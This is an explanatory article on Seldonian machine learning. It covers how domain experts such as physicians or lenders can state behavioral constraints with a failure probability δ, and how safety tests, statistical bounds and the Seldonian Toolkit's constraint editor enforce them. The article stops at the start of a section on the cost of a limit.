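# How people without machine-learning training can set enforceable limits on learning systems

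## What a behavioral constraint is and who writes it

A machine-learning algorithm takes in data and returns a model, which is a rule that might predict a student's grades, sort loan applications or recommend a dose. A behavioral constraint is a limit on how that model may behave, together with the highest probability its author will accept of the algorithm returning a model that breaks the limit. Researchers developed these constraints for people who know their own field well but know very little about machine learning, such as a physician who treats type 1 diabetes. The physician's patient injects insulin before a meal, and a small program called a bolus calculator works out the dose. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much causes dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycemia), which can lead to confusion, coma and death. The physician wants software to improve the calculator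 by learning from records of the patient's past days, but only if low blood sugar becomes no more common than it is now.

The condition fits in one sentence. In UMass Amherst's news release *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, the computer scientist Philip Thomas phrases it as "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia." The physician can also see from a trace whether blood sugar dipped too low, but cannot tell which calculator settings would make such dips more frequent, because that depends on the patient's metabolism. Thomas's research group concludes in UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* that a user should only have to recognize bad behavior and never have to know what causes it.

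### Users, designers and engineers

The user is the person who applies a learning algorithm to a problem and states the limits. Here the user is the physician, but in other settings it may be a teacher, a loan officer or a hiring manager. Users know what counts as harm in their field. The designer is the machine-learning specialist who builds the algorithm and decides which kinds of limit it accepts. Designers know the statistics, but they work before any particular user applies the algorithm, so they cannot know what that user will want to forbid. A software engineer then connects the algorithm to records, devices and screens. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues point out in *Seldonian Toolkit* that this engineer typically has neither the physician's expertise nor the designer's, and they count the disconnect between users and developers among the root causes of unsafe software.

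These distinctions are less clear in real projects. The research group's definition of a user includes both a child with a LEGO robot and a machine-learning researcher working on a self-driving car. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* presents the group's free software as a tool for researchers, data scientists and beginners. The software has a graphical editor for constraints, but building and training a model still requires programming, so a physician would most likely use it through an engineer. The group plans to remove that requirement in future releases.

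The roles determine who has to do the difficult work. UMass Amherst argues that when a learning system misbehaves, people should ask how designers could have enabled the user to prevent it, rather than what the user did wrong.

### Why the usual controls do not suit the user

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a 2019 paper in the journal *Science*, start from what they call the standard approach. Someone specifies a set Θ of allowed models and an objective function f that scores each model θ, and the algorithm looks for the model with the highest score:

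arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ

For a model that predicts numbers, the score f might be the negative mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and truth, multiplied by -1). The algorithm cannot observe a model's true score, so it estimates the score from data. A user who wants to rule out some behavior can change the score or the set of models.

The paper illustrates the difficulty with an invented hiring problem. An employer predicts job applicants' aptitude from a score for the quality of their résumés. Half the applicants belong to group A, whose aptitudes average 1, and half to group B, whose aptitudes average −1. Within each group, aptitudes have a standard deviation of 1, and the résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. The user considers it unfair if predictions are too high for one group and too low for the other, so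 the user measures d, the average prediction error in group A minus that in group B.

Given enough data, ordinary linear regression produces the line "predicted aptitude = ⅔ × résumé score". Group A's average score is 1, so its average prediction is ⅔, which is ⅓ too low. Group B's average prediction is −⅔, which is ⅓ too high. That makes d about −0.67, a large gap when most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. The gap arises because minimizing squared error pulls predictions toward the overall average, a cause few hiring managers would work out. It occurs even though the groups are equal in size, the records are accurate, and the algorithm isn't given anyone's group, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

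One remedy is to add a penalty for unfairness to the score:

f(θ) = −MSE(θ) − λ·|d(θ)|

Here MSE is the mean squared error and λ is a weight that someone has to choose. Thomas and colleagues found by simulation that if the manager will tolerate a gap of at most 0.1, λ has to be about 4.9. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), reports that at half that value, 2.45, the average gap is well above 0.1, and at double, 9.8, the gap is small enough but the predictions are less accurate than they need to be. The researchers could find 4.9 only because they had invented the population and could draw as much data from it as they liked, which an employer cannot do. A manager can judge a tolerance of 0.1 because it is in the same units as the prediction errors, but the right λ depends on how large the squared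 error turns out to be.

Even a well-chosen λ works only on average. With a small data set, a model can show no gap on the records at hand and a large one on new applicants. Multiobjective methods compute the Pareto frontier, the set of models that cannot improve on one goal without getting worse on another. The user still has to pick a model from that set, which amounts to picking λ.

Newer methods still have this problem. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, observe that users want an outcome, such as risk below some level, but the available algorithms require a penalty weight or a cap on how far the new model may move from the old one. Users must then find out by trial and error which setting produces which outcome, which uses up scarce data. Their method lets users specify the risk level directly, though it bounds the average loss rather than the probability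 of ending up with an unacceptable model.

Penalties are appropriate for trading off goals of similar importance. In diabetes treatment, high insulin levels over many years cause some harm, so it makes sense to balance the amount injected against control of blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues would keep that tradeoff in the objective but limit hypoglycemia with a constraint, because they consider it too serious to trade off.

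The user might instead remove every unacceptable model from the set Θ before training starts. In the hiring problem, the manager would keep only lines with a gap of at most 0.1, but would need the true distribution of aptitudes, résumé scores and group membership to identify them. The physician would need a list of all calculator settings that do not increase low blood sugar in this patient, which is what the software was supposed to find. Such hard restrictions work well where engineers already have a detailed model of the system, as in much of control theory.

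A classical chance constraint is less strict. It allows a model to cause harm occasionally, provided that

Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where W stands for circumstances the model will meet (the surroundings of a robot, say) and g is above zero when harm results. This suits problems in which no model is perfectly safe. The catch is that most methods for solving such problems require the user to know the distribution of W. Later variants accept a family of possible distributions, or samples in place of a formula, but they tend to add strong assumptions about the mathematical shape of the problem. Thomas and colleagues knew of none that could handle even the hiring example.

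### The constraint, symbol by symbol

Their alternative moves the probability from the model to the algorithm that produces it:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

- D is the entire training data set. It is a random variable, since a different sample of applicants or days would have produced different data.
- a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the model it returns when it runs on D.
- g is the constraint function, which assigns a number to each model. Above zero, the model behaves unacceptably; at zero or below, it is acceptable.
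- δ is the failure probability, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable model.
- Pr is a probability over possible data sets. Nothing else in the formula is random, and if the algorithm uses random numbers internally, they count as part of D.

The user supplies g and δ. In the hiring problem, g(θ) = |d(θ)| − 0.1. For insulin, the physician can mark each recorded day when blood sugar fell dangerously low, and g is then the expected share of such days under the new settings minus the expected share under the current ones. The user has to define g but doesn't need to know its value for any model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train three small language models under the same formula, with g equal to the expected harmfulness of a model's responses minus a tolerance.

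The designer's task is to find an algorithm that works for whatever g the user picks from some broad class. Thomas and colleagues write it as a Seldonian optimization problem, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels who reasons about the future in probabilities:

arg max f(a), over all algorithms a in 𝒜, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i from 1 to n

The search is over a set 𝒜 of algorithms, which f now scores, subject to n constraints. Finding the best algorithm is generally intractable, so a Seldonian algorithm only has to satisfy the constraints, though it is also designed to score well on f. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm satisfies them approximately, because its guarantee depends on assumptions such as normally distributed averages. Either kind may return No Solution Found (NSF) instead of a model, which is acceptable when the physician can keep the existing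 treatment.

Each δ limits the probability of breaking one constraint, so a user with two constraints at δ = 0.05 could face a probability of up to 0.10 that the returned model breaks at least one. The user can control this joint probability by combining both constraints into a single g that is zero when the model meets both and one otherwise.

Thomas and colleagues rejected requiring that a model be acceptable with probability 1 − δ given the data, because a particular model either is acceptable or is not, so its probability of being acceptable is 0 or 1. Requiring each model to pass a test with error rate δ is not enough either. When an algorithm chooses among many models, each unacceptable one may pass its test by chance, and the probability of returning an unacceptable model can reach δ times the number of models. With δ = 0.05 and twenty candidates, that bound is 1, which guarantees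 nothing.

### What δ = 0.05 promises

If a hundred hospitals each collected a fresh data set from the same source and ran the same algorithm on it with δ = 0.05, at most about 5 of the 100 runs would return an unacceptable model. This guarantee applies to the procedure, so a physician cannot use δ to determine whether a particular model is acceptable.

Runs that end in NSF count as successes. If data are so scarce that 80 of the 100 runs return no model, the formula still permits 5 of the 20 returned models to be unacceptable.

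The user limits how often a single model causes harm through g, not δ. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies tumors as benign or malignant. The user might define g so that a network is acceptable only if its probability of calling a malignant tumor benign is at most 0.1%. With δ = 0.05, at most about 5 in 100 training runs return a network that exceeds this rate. Lowering δ to 0.01 makes unacceptable networks rarer, but an acceptable network may still miss one malignant tumor in a thousand. To reduce that rate, the user has to rewrite g. The value of δ also doesn't limit how bad a failure can be, because a network that misses 0.2% of malignant tumors and one that misses 20% both count equally as breaking the constraint.

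Calling δ the "confidence level" can mislead users. Hoag and colleagues use that name, but in the same passage they describe δ = 0.001 as 99.9% confidence. A UMass Amherst tutorial uses it for the maximum probability of failure. A user who reads the term in its ordinary statistical sense and enters 0.95 has accepted up to a 95% chance of an unacceptable model.

### Measures that compare groups

Many behavioral constraints concern how a model treats different groups of people, and the common measures are all calculated from a few counts. The example below uses invented figures for a model that decides on 200 loan applications, where "positive" means that the model approves the loan.

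| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 54 | 32 |
| Would repay, refused | 6 | 8 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 12 |
| Would default, refused | 32 | 48 |
| **Positive rate** (approved, out of everyone) | 62/100 = 0.62 | 44/100 = 0.44 |
| **False positive rate** (approved, out of those who would default) | 8/40 = 0.20 | 12/60 = 0.20 |
| **False negative rate** (refused, out of those who would repay) | 6/60 = 0.10 | 8/40 = 0.20 |

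The fairness definitions compare these rates between the groups.

| Measure | What it requires | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal positive rates | Gap of 0.18 |
| Predictive equality | Equal false positive rates | No gap |
| Equal opportunity | Equal false negative rates | Gap of 0.10 |
| Equalized odds | Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates | Fails, because false negative rates differ |
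| Disparate-impact ratio | Lower positive rate divided by the higher one, at least 0.8 | 0.44/0.62 = 0.71 |

The 0.8 threshold comes from the "80% rule" for hiring, which a California advisory committee developed in 1971. For example, under this rule an employer that hires 50% of its male applicants should hire at least 40% of its female applicants.

Most models can't be expected to achieve exact equality, so the user adds a tolerance ε. Hoag and colleagues write demographic parity between men and women as the absolute difference in positive rates minus 0.15, which must not exceed zero. For the loan model, the result is 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03, so the model is unacceptable. With the same tolerance applied to equal opportunity, the result is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, and the model passes. The outcome depends on which measure the lender chooses, and machine-learning expertise doesn't help with that choice.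 Both results are only estimates, because g is defined by the rates among all applicants, and the rates in 200 records can differ from those.

### What the framework leaves to the user

Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not give machines morality or human-like values, and that it does not prevent undesirable behavior the user never considered. Both points follow from the formula, because g is the only part that expresses the user's wishes. For example, in the language-model work of Chittepu and colleagues, g relies on a harm score that a second model learned from people's comparisons of responses, so the guarantee covers only harm that the score detects. Similarly, the physician's limit on low blood sugar comes with a guarantee only about low blood sugar. The objective function may also steer the calculator away from very high blood sugar, but without a second constraint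 there is no stated probability that it will.

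## How an algorithm guarantees a limit it is given

Thomas and colleagues split their algorithm into two parts so that it can meet a user's constraint without knowing the distribution behind the data. One part looks for a good model, and the other checks that model on records that were not used to find it.

### From data to a model or NSF

1. The algorithm divides the data set D into candidate data and safety data.
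2. Candidate selection uses the candidate data to pick a single model, the candidate.
3. The safety test uses the safety data to compute an upper bound on g for that candidate. The bound is at or above the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is zero or below, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns NSF.

The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test, which would work even if the algorithm picked its candidate at random. Candidate selection makes the algorithm useful, because it has to find a model that performs well and passes the test.

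For each model it considers, candidate selection predicts the upper bound that the safety test will compute, given the number of safety records. If the model is expected to pass, its score is its prediction error. If it is expected to fail, it scores worse than any model expected to pass, and the score worsens with the size of the predicted violation, which steers the search toward acceptable models. A candidate usually looks better on the data used to select it than on new data, so Thomas and colleagues double the width of the predicted interval in their general-purpose algorithm. They don't know whether doubling is enough for the algorithm to stop returning NSF ("No Solution Found") as data accumulate, even when a clearly acceptable model exists.

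The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* shows a complete run of the research group's free software. It generates 1,000 points in which y equals x plus random noise, then uses the software to fit a line whose mean squared error must be between 1.25 and 2.0, with δ = 0.1 for each limit. The lower limit is artificial, added to conflict with the objective of making the error small. The software uses 400 points to select a line with slope 0.17 and intercept 0.17, and tests it on the other 600. The error on those 600 points is about 1.61, and the test's bounds on the true error are 1.49 and 1.73, so the line passes. The true error can be calculated because the data are synthetic, and it is about 1.71, which is within the bounds but noticeably higher than the error on the 600 points.

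There is no standard way to divide the data. Thomas and colleagues use 20% for selection and 80% for testing in their regression algorithms, while the tutorial uses 40% and 60%. Using more data for testing makes the bound tighter but leaves fewer records for finding a good candidate.

Many methods for training under constraints have no safety test. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) presents an algorithm for training models to meet exact equalities, such as identical approval rates in every group. The algorithm adjusts the penalty weight on each constraint during training, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. The paper also bounds the difference between the best achievable score and the score the method computes from samples, assuming a flexible enough model and certain smoothness conditions. However, the user cannot set a δ, and the algorithm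 cannot return NSF. A designer could use such a method for candidate selection and add a safety test, but the limit would then need a tolerance, since no finite sample can confirm that two rates are exactly equal.

### Why the test needs unseen data

Suppose the algorithm skipped the split and tested the candidate model on the same records it had used for selection. With many models to choose from, some unacceptable ones show a small gap in those records by chance, and the algorithm tends to pick them because it selects for small gaps. Prinster and colleagues describe this as a bias toward underestimating the true risk. The statistical bounds in the safety test assume that the model was fixed before the test records were drawn, which is false if those records were used to choose it.

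This rule applies to every part of the model. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial J* trains a network to classify gender from 23,700 images of faces. To save computation, it first trains the whole network on half of the images without any constraint, then retrains only the final layer under a fairness constraint. The other half can serve as safety data only because the earlier layers were not trained on it. A user who starts from someone else's pre-trained network has to test it on records that its makers did not use, which may mean collecting new ones. The software also doesn't shuffle records before splitting them, so a user whose file is sorted by date or branch has to shuffle it first. Otherwise the safety data may represent a different population from the candidate data.

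### Hoeffding's inequality and the lender's test

The safety test needs a bound that holds whatever the distribution of the data. One such bound is Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963. Take m independent measurements of a quantity whose smallest and largest possible values are b apart. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true average ≤ sample average + b·√(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

The margin shrinks with the square root of m, so halving the margin takes four times as many records. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 takes only about 54% more records for the same margin, because δ appears inside a logarithm. The inequality assumes that the records are independent, and the result applies to future cases only if they come from the same population as the records.

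A hypothetical lender wants the approval rates of two groups to differ by at most 0.15, with δ = 0.05. On the safety data, the candidate model approves 62% of group A and 55% of group B. The observed gap is 0.07, less than half the limit, but the true gap could be larger.

The algorithm first computes an interval for each approval rate. It assigns half of δ, or 0.025, to each rate and splits that equally between the two ends of the interval, so each end gets 0.0125. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, so b = 1. With n safety records per group, each interval extends √(ln(1/0.0125) / (2n)) on either side of the observed rate, which is about √(2.19/n).

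| | 500 records per group | 5,000 records per group |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width of each interval | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Group A's approval rate | 0.554 to 0.686 | 0.599 to 0.641 |
| Group B's approval rate | 0.484 to 0.616 | 0.529 to 0.571 |
| Largest possible gap | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Upper bound on g | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Result | NSF | Model returned |

The largest gap the two intervals allow is the top of A's interval minus the bottom of B's. Each interval misses its true rate with probability at most 0.025, so the probability that at least one misses is at most 0.05. If both intervals contain their true rates, the true gap cannot exceed the figure in the table.

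Passing requires the two half-widths to add up to at most 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08, or 0.04 each if the groups are the same size. This takes about 1,370 records per group. If the observed gap were 0.12 instead of 0.07, the lender would need about 9,700 per group, because the half-widths could add up to only 0.03. With only 300 records from group B, B's half-width alone exceeds 0.08, so the result is NSF however many applicants the lender has from group A.

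The same procedure works for other formulas. For the 80% rule, the algorithm divides the bottom of B's interval by the top of A's to get a lower bound on the ratio. With 5,000 records per group the bound is 0.83, so the model passes, but with 500 it drops to 0.71 and the model does not pass. Thomas and colleagues use this approach for measures such as disparate impact, where no unbiased estimate of the whole formula is available. When a formula contains more rates, or several constraints share one δ, each interval gets a smaller share of δ and becomes wider.

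Combining intervals can require more data than necessary, because it assumes that both rates are at their least favorable ends at once. For simple differences, Thomas and colleagues instead pair each person in one group with a person in the other and bound the average difference directly. In the lender's case, this would lower the requirement from 1,370 records per group to about 1,150.

### Approximate bounds that need less data

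Hoeffding's inequality takes no account of how much the measurements actually vary. If prediction errors could be as large as 6 but almost always stay below 1, the margin still reflects the 6. Student's t-test uses the sample standard deviation s instead:

true average ≤ sample average + t·s/√m

where t is a number from a standard table that depends on δ and m. Using t-based intervals, the lender would need about 760 records per group. The savings are larger in the hiring example from the previous section. Thomas and colleagues found that their Hoeffding version needed records on about 300,000 applicants before it returned a model more often than not, while the t-test version needed about 10,000.

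Another option is the bootstrap. It draws thousands of new samples with replacement from the safety data, calculates the average of each, and uses a high percentile of those averages as the upper bound.

An algorithm that uses either method is quasi-Seldonian. Chittepu and colleagues note that the t-test's intervals are exact only when the sum of the measurements follows a normal distribution. Averages of many records usually come close to this, and in the hiring simulations the t-test version still returned unacceptable models at a rate below δ. Thomas and colleagues note that medical researchers routinely accept these methods, even in high-risk studies. They also insist that designers state an algorithm's assumptions, since a user may not know them.

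The approximation can fail badly for rare harms. Suppose a physician requires that dangerously low blood sugar occur on at most 0.5% of days, and a candidate model's true rate is 1%. If the days are independent, there is a 37% chance that 100 test days include no such episode. The sample average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t-test's upper bound is zero and the model passes. The failure probability is therefore at least 37%, although the physician asked for at most 5%. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because every new sample it draws from those 100 days also contains no episodes.

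Hoeffding's inequality avoids this error, but it would require about 60,000 days without an episode. For a simple rate like this one, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution keeps the full guarantee and needs about 600 such days. Thomas and colleagues also suggest an inequality by Maurer and Pontil, which uses the observed variance but does not assume a normal distribution. The designer chooses the bound, and that choice can determine whether a physician with two years of one patient's records gets a model or NSF.

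### Testing a policy before anyone uses it

The lender can run a candidate on old applications and count the approvals. A physician can't do the same with a new insulin policy (a rule for choosing doses), because the records show only what happened after the doses the old policy chose. Importance sampling gets around this by giving each record a weight:

weight = probability of the action under the new policy / probability of the action under the old policy

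Suppose a calculator chooses at random each day between setting A, with probability 0.8, and setting B, with probability 0.2. Over 100 days, it uses A on 80 days and B on 20. Low blood sugar occurs on 4 of the A days and 2 of the B days. The new policy would use A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, so each A day gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each B day gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimated frequency of low blood sugar under the new policy is (4 × 0.25 + 2 × 4)/100 = 9%, compared with 6% under the old one. The safety test then puts bounds around these estimates as it would around any other average.

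The method requires that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one might take, and that the probability of each action is known. If the calculator had always used setting A, the records would contain no information about setting B. In their diabetes simulations, Thomas and colleagues meet this requirement by drawing the calculator's settings at random each day from a specified range.

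Large changes in policy take more records to test than small ones. With weights of up to 4, a weighted outcome can be anywhere from 0 to 4, so b in Hoeffding's inequality is 4 instead of 1 and the same margin takes 16 times as many records. If an outcome depends on a series of decisions, the weights multiply, so ten decisions with a ratio of 2 each give a weight of 1,024. Drawing the settings once a day avoids this, because each day then involves only one random choice.

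### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues use the same ratio to decide how far a new policy may depart from an old one. Their method, conformal policy control, starts with a policy that is already safe and another that someone has optimized for performance. It then caps the ratio between them at a number β:

π_β(action) is proportional to the smaller of π_new(action) and β × π_safe(action)

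In the insulin example, a cap of 1.5 makes the calculator use setting B on 60% of days rather than 80%, and the estimated frequency of low blood sugar is 8% rather than 9%. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy.

The user states the highest acceptable average loss, α. The algorithm starts with a small β and raises it step by step. At each step it estimates the loss from the safe policy's reweighted records and adds an allowance for the next case having the worst possible loss. It stops before the total exceeds α. This doesn't require retraining the optimized model, and the user can change α later with some extra computation.

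The guarantee is that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × s

where B is the largest possible loss and s measures how much the chosen β would change, on average, if one record were replaced by another. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and s = 0.02, the average loss could reach 0.069. The result assumes that the starting policy really does have an average loss of α or less, that losses are bounded, that the probabilities under both policies can be computed, and that the kinds of cases the policy faces don't change. It also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute in practice, so the researchers approximate them.

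Neither this guarantee on the average loss nor a Seldonian algorithm's guarantee implies the other. Suppose half of all data sets lead to a policy with a loss of 0 and the other half to one with a loss of 0.10. The average is 0.05, which meets α = 0.05, but half of the policies exceed that limit. A Seldonian algorithm with the same limit and δ = 0.05 would return a policy that exceeds it in at most 5% of runs. But if those policies had a loss of 1 and the rest had a loss of 0.05, the average would be almost 0.10. A physician who will use one policy on one patient has more reason to want the Seldonian guarantee. Prinster and colleagues consider an average the natural measure for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about individual decisions.

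An average is also easier to guarantee. The same researchers filtered false claims out of a language model's medical answers with a related procedure that controls the average share of false claims. It kept at least as many true claims as a method with a high-probability guarantee, and often many more. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simplified biological design problem. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Conformal policy control kept violations near the level the user chose, and moderate control led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts.

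### What happens when a user runs the algorithm again

A lender who gets NSF will probably edit the limit and try again. Each run can return an unacceptable model with probability up to δ, so the probability that at least one of k runs does so can reach kδ. With δ = 0.05, that is 0.25 after five runs. A hospital that retrains a model every month at the same δ can reach 0.60 within a year, even if nobody edits the limit.

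Even kδ is too low if the user learns more from a run than whether it passed. The Seldonian Toolkit can also print the upper bounds from the safety test. If the lender uses them to decide what to change, the next candidate depends on the safety data, so those data are no longer unseen.

A lender who asked for a gap of at most 0.10 and got NSF can keep the same candidate and accept a gap of up to 0.112 without weakening the statistical guarantee. With 5,000 records per group, the bound of 0.112 holds with 95% probability regardless of the tolerance. This reasoning doesn't cover running the algorithm again with a looser tolerance, because candidate selection may then pick another model.

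The simplest fix is to set aside some records for a single final test. The lender can then edit the limit as often as necessary using the other data, and δ applies in full to that final test. Collecting fresh safety data for every run keeps each test valid, but the total failure probability still grows with the number of runs.

To control the total, the user can divide δ among the runs. Five runs at 0.01 each keep the total at 0.05, if each run either uses fresh safety data or reveals only whether it passed. In the lender's case, this raises the requirement from 1,370 records per group to about 1,870. A user who doesn't know how many runs there will be can allow δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on, since these shares never add up to more than δ.

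Confidence sequences help when data arrive gradually. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance, so checking it after every new batch increases the chance of error. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, and all of them simultaneously contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With one, a hospital could keep testing the same candidate until the evidence was sufficient. Thomas and colleagues suggest using these sequences to build an algorithm whose total failure probability stays below δ however often it runs, but they leave its design to future work.

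### Getting more from the same records

When the data are split, the records used to select a model do not help test it. If the designer can list a few possible models in advance, the algorithm can test all of them on all the data. Thomas and colleagues do this for insulin policies. They divide δ equally among the tests of the l candidates and the estimate for the current treatment, so each gets δ/(l + 1). The algorithm then returns the most promising candidate that passes. Under Hoeffding's inequality, testing 20 candidates this way takes about twice as many records as testing one.

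*Available Guardrails* (2026) avoids this division for models that answer only when their confidence score exceeds a threshold. The method uses one part of the data to choose a starting threshold, then tests lower and lower thresholds on another part and stops at the first failure. If no threshold passes, the model abstains. Each test can use the full δ when the order of the tests is fixed in advance. The procedure can return an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one it tests passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

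*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole data set for both selection and testing, even with thousands of candidate policies. Its algorithm adds random noise when it selects a shortlist, so that no single record has much influence on the selection. Because the shortlist then depends only weakly on the data, a small correction makes the test valid on the same records. At the noise level used in the experiments, the correction tightens the allowed failure probability from 0.10 to about 0.08. If no policy on the shortlist passes, the algorithm keeps the current one.

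The researchers applied the method to a technology company that wanted its text messages to increase user retention without raising costs by more than 50%. There were 2,949 possible policies and about 13,000 records for testing them. The new algorithm was up to 300% more likely than other methods, including splitting the data, to find a policy that passed. The method requires a finite list of policies, as well as records from an experiment in which the probability of each action is known. The results come from repeated samples of those 13,000 records, using estimates in place of the true effects. Most of the company's 1.2 million records had already been used to create the list of policies, so the improvement applies only to the final stage of selection and testing.

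## Writing limits as formulas: typed expressions and graphical editors

The safety test works for any constraint function g that the algorithm can bound, but the user needs a way to supply g. Thomas and colleagues built three interfaces for this, one for each type of learning algorithm in their 2019 paper. For models that predict numbers, the user supplies a statistic that a program can compute from data. For yes-or-no decisions, the user types an expression built from error rates. For policies such as insulin dosing, the user supplies a score that marks bad outcomes.

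### A statistic, an expression or a score

The statistic is a function ĝ(θ, D) that takes a model and some data and returns a number. Its average value is g:

g(θ) = E[ĝ(θ, D)]

Thomas and colleagues give expected financial loss as an example. Suppose a lender will accept an average loss of at most $50 per application. For each past application, the function could return the loss minus 50, counting the loss as zero unless the model would have approved the application and the borrower defaulted. The lender doesn't need to know the expected loss of any model, but someone has to write the function as code.

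The function's average must also equal the quantity the user cares about, which rules out many ratios. Suppose group A's approval rate is always 0.4, while samples from group B show 0.4 half the time and 0.6 otherwise. Group B's true rate is 0.5, so the true ratio of A's rate to B's is 0.8, but the sample ratios average about 0.83.

Typed expressions avoid this problem because the algorithm bounds each rate separately before combining them. UMass Amherst gives two examples for a model that predicts whether a student's grade average will be above 3.0, where FN is the false negative rate:

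| FN[male] − FN[female] | ≤ 0.1

max(FN[male]/FN[female], FN[female]/FN[male]) < 1.1

A user can limit either the difference between the error rates for men and women or the ratio of those rates. Both limits require the rates to be similar, but they can give opposite answers. If the rates are 0.02 and 0.04, the difference is well within a limit of 0.1, but one rate is twice the other, which a limit on the ratio may not allow. The user has to decide whether the difference or the ratio matters more.

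The outcome score requires the least mathematics. In the insulin example, a history H is the record of one day, and the user gives it a score r′(H), such as −1 if blood sugar fell dangerously low and 0 otherwise. The constraint compares the proposed policy θ with the current policy θ₀:

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ]

In the importance-sampling example, low blood sugar would rise from 6% of days to 9%, so g = −0.06 + 0.09 = 0.03 and the new policy is unacceptable.

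The physician only has to recognize a bad day, because the algorithm can reweight the same scored days for every policy it considers.

A score can also reflect severity. In their diabetes simulations, Thomas and colleagues used a measure with particularly large penalties for dangerously low blood sugar. But with such a score, fewer mild episodes can offset more severe ones. Suppose a mild episode scores −1 and a severe one −10. Over 100 days, ten mild episodes and one severe episode give the same average as two severe episodes alone, so the constraint would allow severe episodes to double. A physician who objects to that needs a separate constraint on severe episodes. The constraint also compares the new treatment only with the current one and sets no absolute limit, so if low blood sugar now occurs on 20% of days, it may stay at 20%.

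### How the algorithm reads a typed formula

Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, explains how the typed language works. Earlier Seldonian algorithms accepted only a single average under a single condition, minus a tolerance:

g(θ) = E[H | C] − τ

This form covers a limit on one error rate. For example, H can be 1 when the model approves a loan and 0 otherwise, and C can be the condition that the applicant is a woman who would default. Giguere's form combines several such averages, written φ₁ to φₖ:

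g(θ) = f(φ₁(θ), …, φₖ(θ))

The user types f using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, absolute value, minimum and maximum. The conditions inside the averages can contain comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not".

A parser turns the text into a tree. For the formula abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15, where PR is the positive rate, the branches end in the two rates and the number 0.15. The algorithm computes an interval for each rate, as in the lender's test in the previous section, then applies the formula's operations to these intervals to get an upper bound on g.

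Giguere tested these bounds using records of 5,278 people convicted of crimes. The experiment used one trained model, five fairness definitions and 1,000 random samples of 1,000 records each. For every definition, at least 95% of the upper bounds were above the true value of g, as δ = 0.05 requires. The bounds for equalized odds were much higher than the true value, so an algorithm using them would reject some acceptable models.

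### Building a constraint in the graphical editor

The research group's free software, the Seldonian Toolkit, uses a similar language. According to its *Overview*, a formula can contain the four arithmetic operators, the functions min, max, abs and exp, constants, and named rates such as PR or FPR (the false positive rate). A vertical bar restricts a rate to part of the data. For example, (FPR | [F,R1]) is the false positive rate among women in a racial group labeled R1.

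Users can type these formulas or assemble them from blocks in an editor that runs in a web browser. Suppose a lender wants approval rates for men and women to differ by at most 0.15. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation* gives the procedure, which for this limit is as follows:

1. Upload the data as a CSV file and name its columns, including the sensitive attributes. Here these are Male and Female.
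2. Drag an "abs" block into the constraint area.
3. Drag a "PR" block onto the "abs" block, click it and choose Male from the menu. It now reads (PR | [Male]).
4. Drag a minus sign and another "PR" block onto the "abs" block, and choose Female for the new rate.
5. Drag a second minus sign to the right of the "abs" block.
6. Type 0.15 into the constant block and drag it to the end.
7. Enter δ, for example 0.05, and press Submit.

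The result is abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15. The lender doesn't need to add "≤ 0", because the engine (the part of the software that trains and tests models) applies it automatically. The editor saves everything in a specification file, which an engineer loads into the engine with a few lines of Python. The engine builds the tree, then runs candidate selection and the safety test.

Buttons in the editor fill in five common constraints (disparate impact, demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive equality), which the user can then edit. If the user has listed fewer than two sensitive attributes, the editor inserts "M,F". A lender who wants to compare age groups but presses a button before listing them gets a formula about men and women. The Seldonian Toolkit's credit-risk tutorial warns that its fairness definitions are only examples and may be wrong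 for real use.

Some changes that sound simple take more work. Nobody can edit a constant once it is in the formula, so tightening the tolerance from 0.15 to 0.10 means replacing the block. The typed version accepts "<=" and ">=" but rejects "<", so UMass Amherst's ratio example would produce an error in the current software. The five ready-made constraints compare two groups. For the largest gap among three, the user has to nest functions, because max and min each take only two arguments:

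max(max((PR | [A]), (PR | [B])), (PR | [C])) − min(min((PR | [A]), (PR | [B])), (PR | [C])) − 0.15

### Seeing what a limit costs

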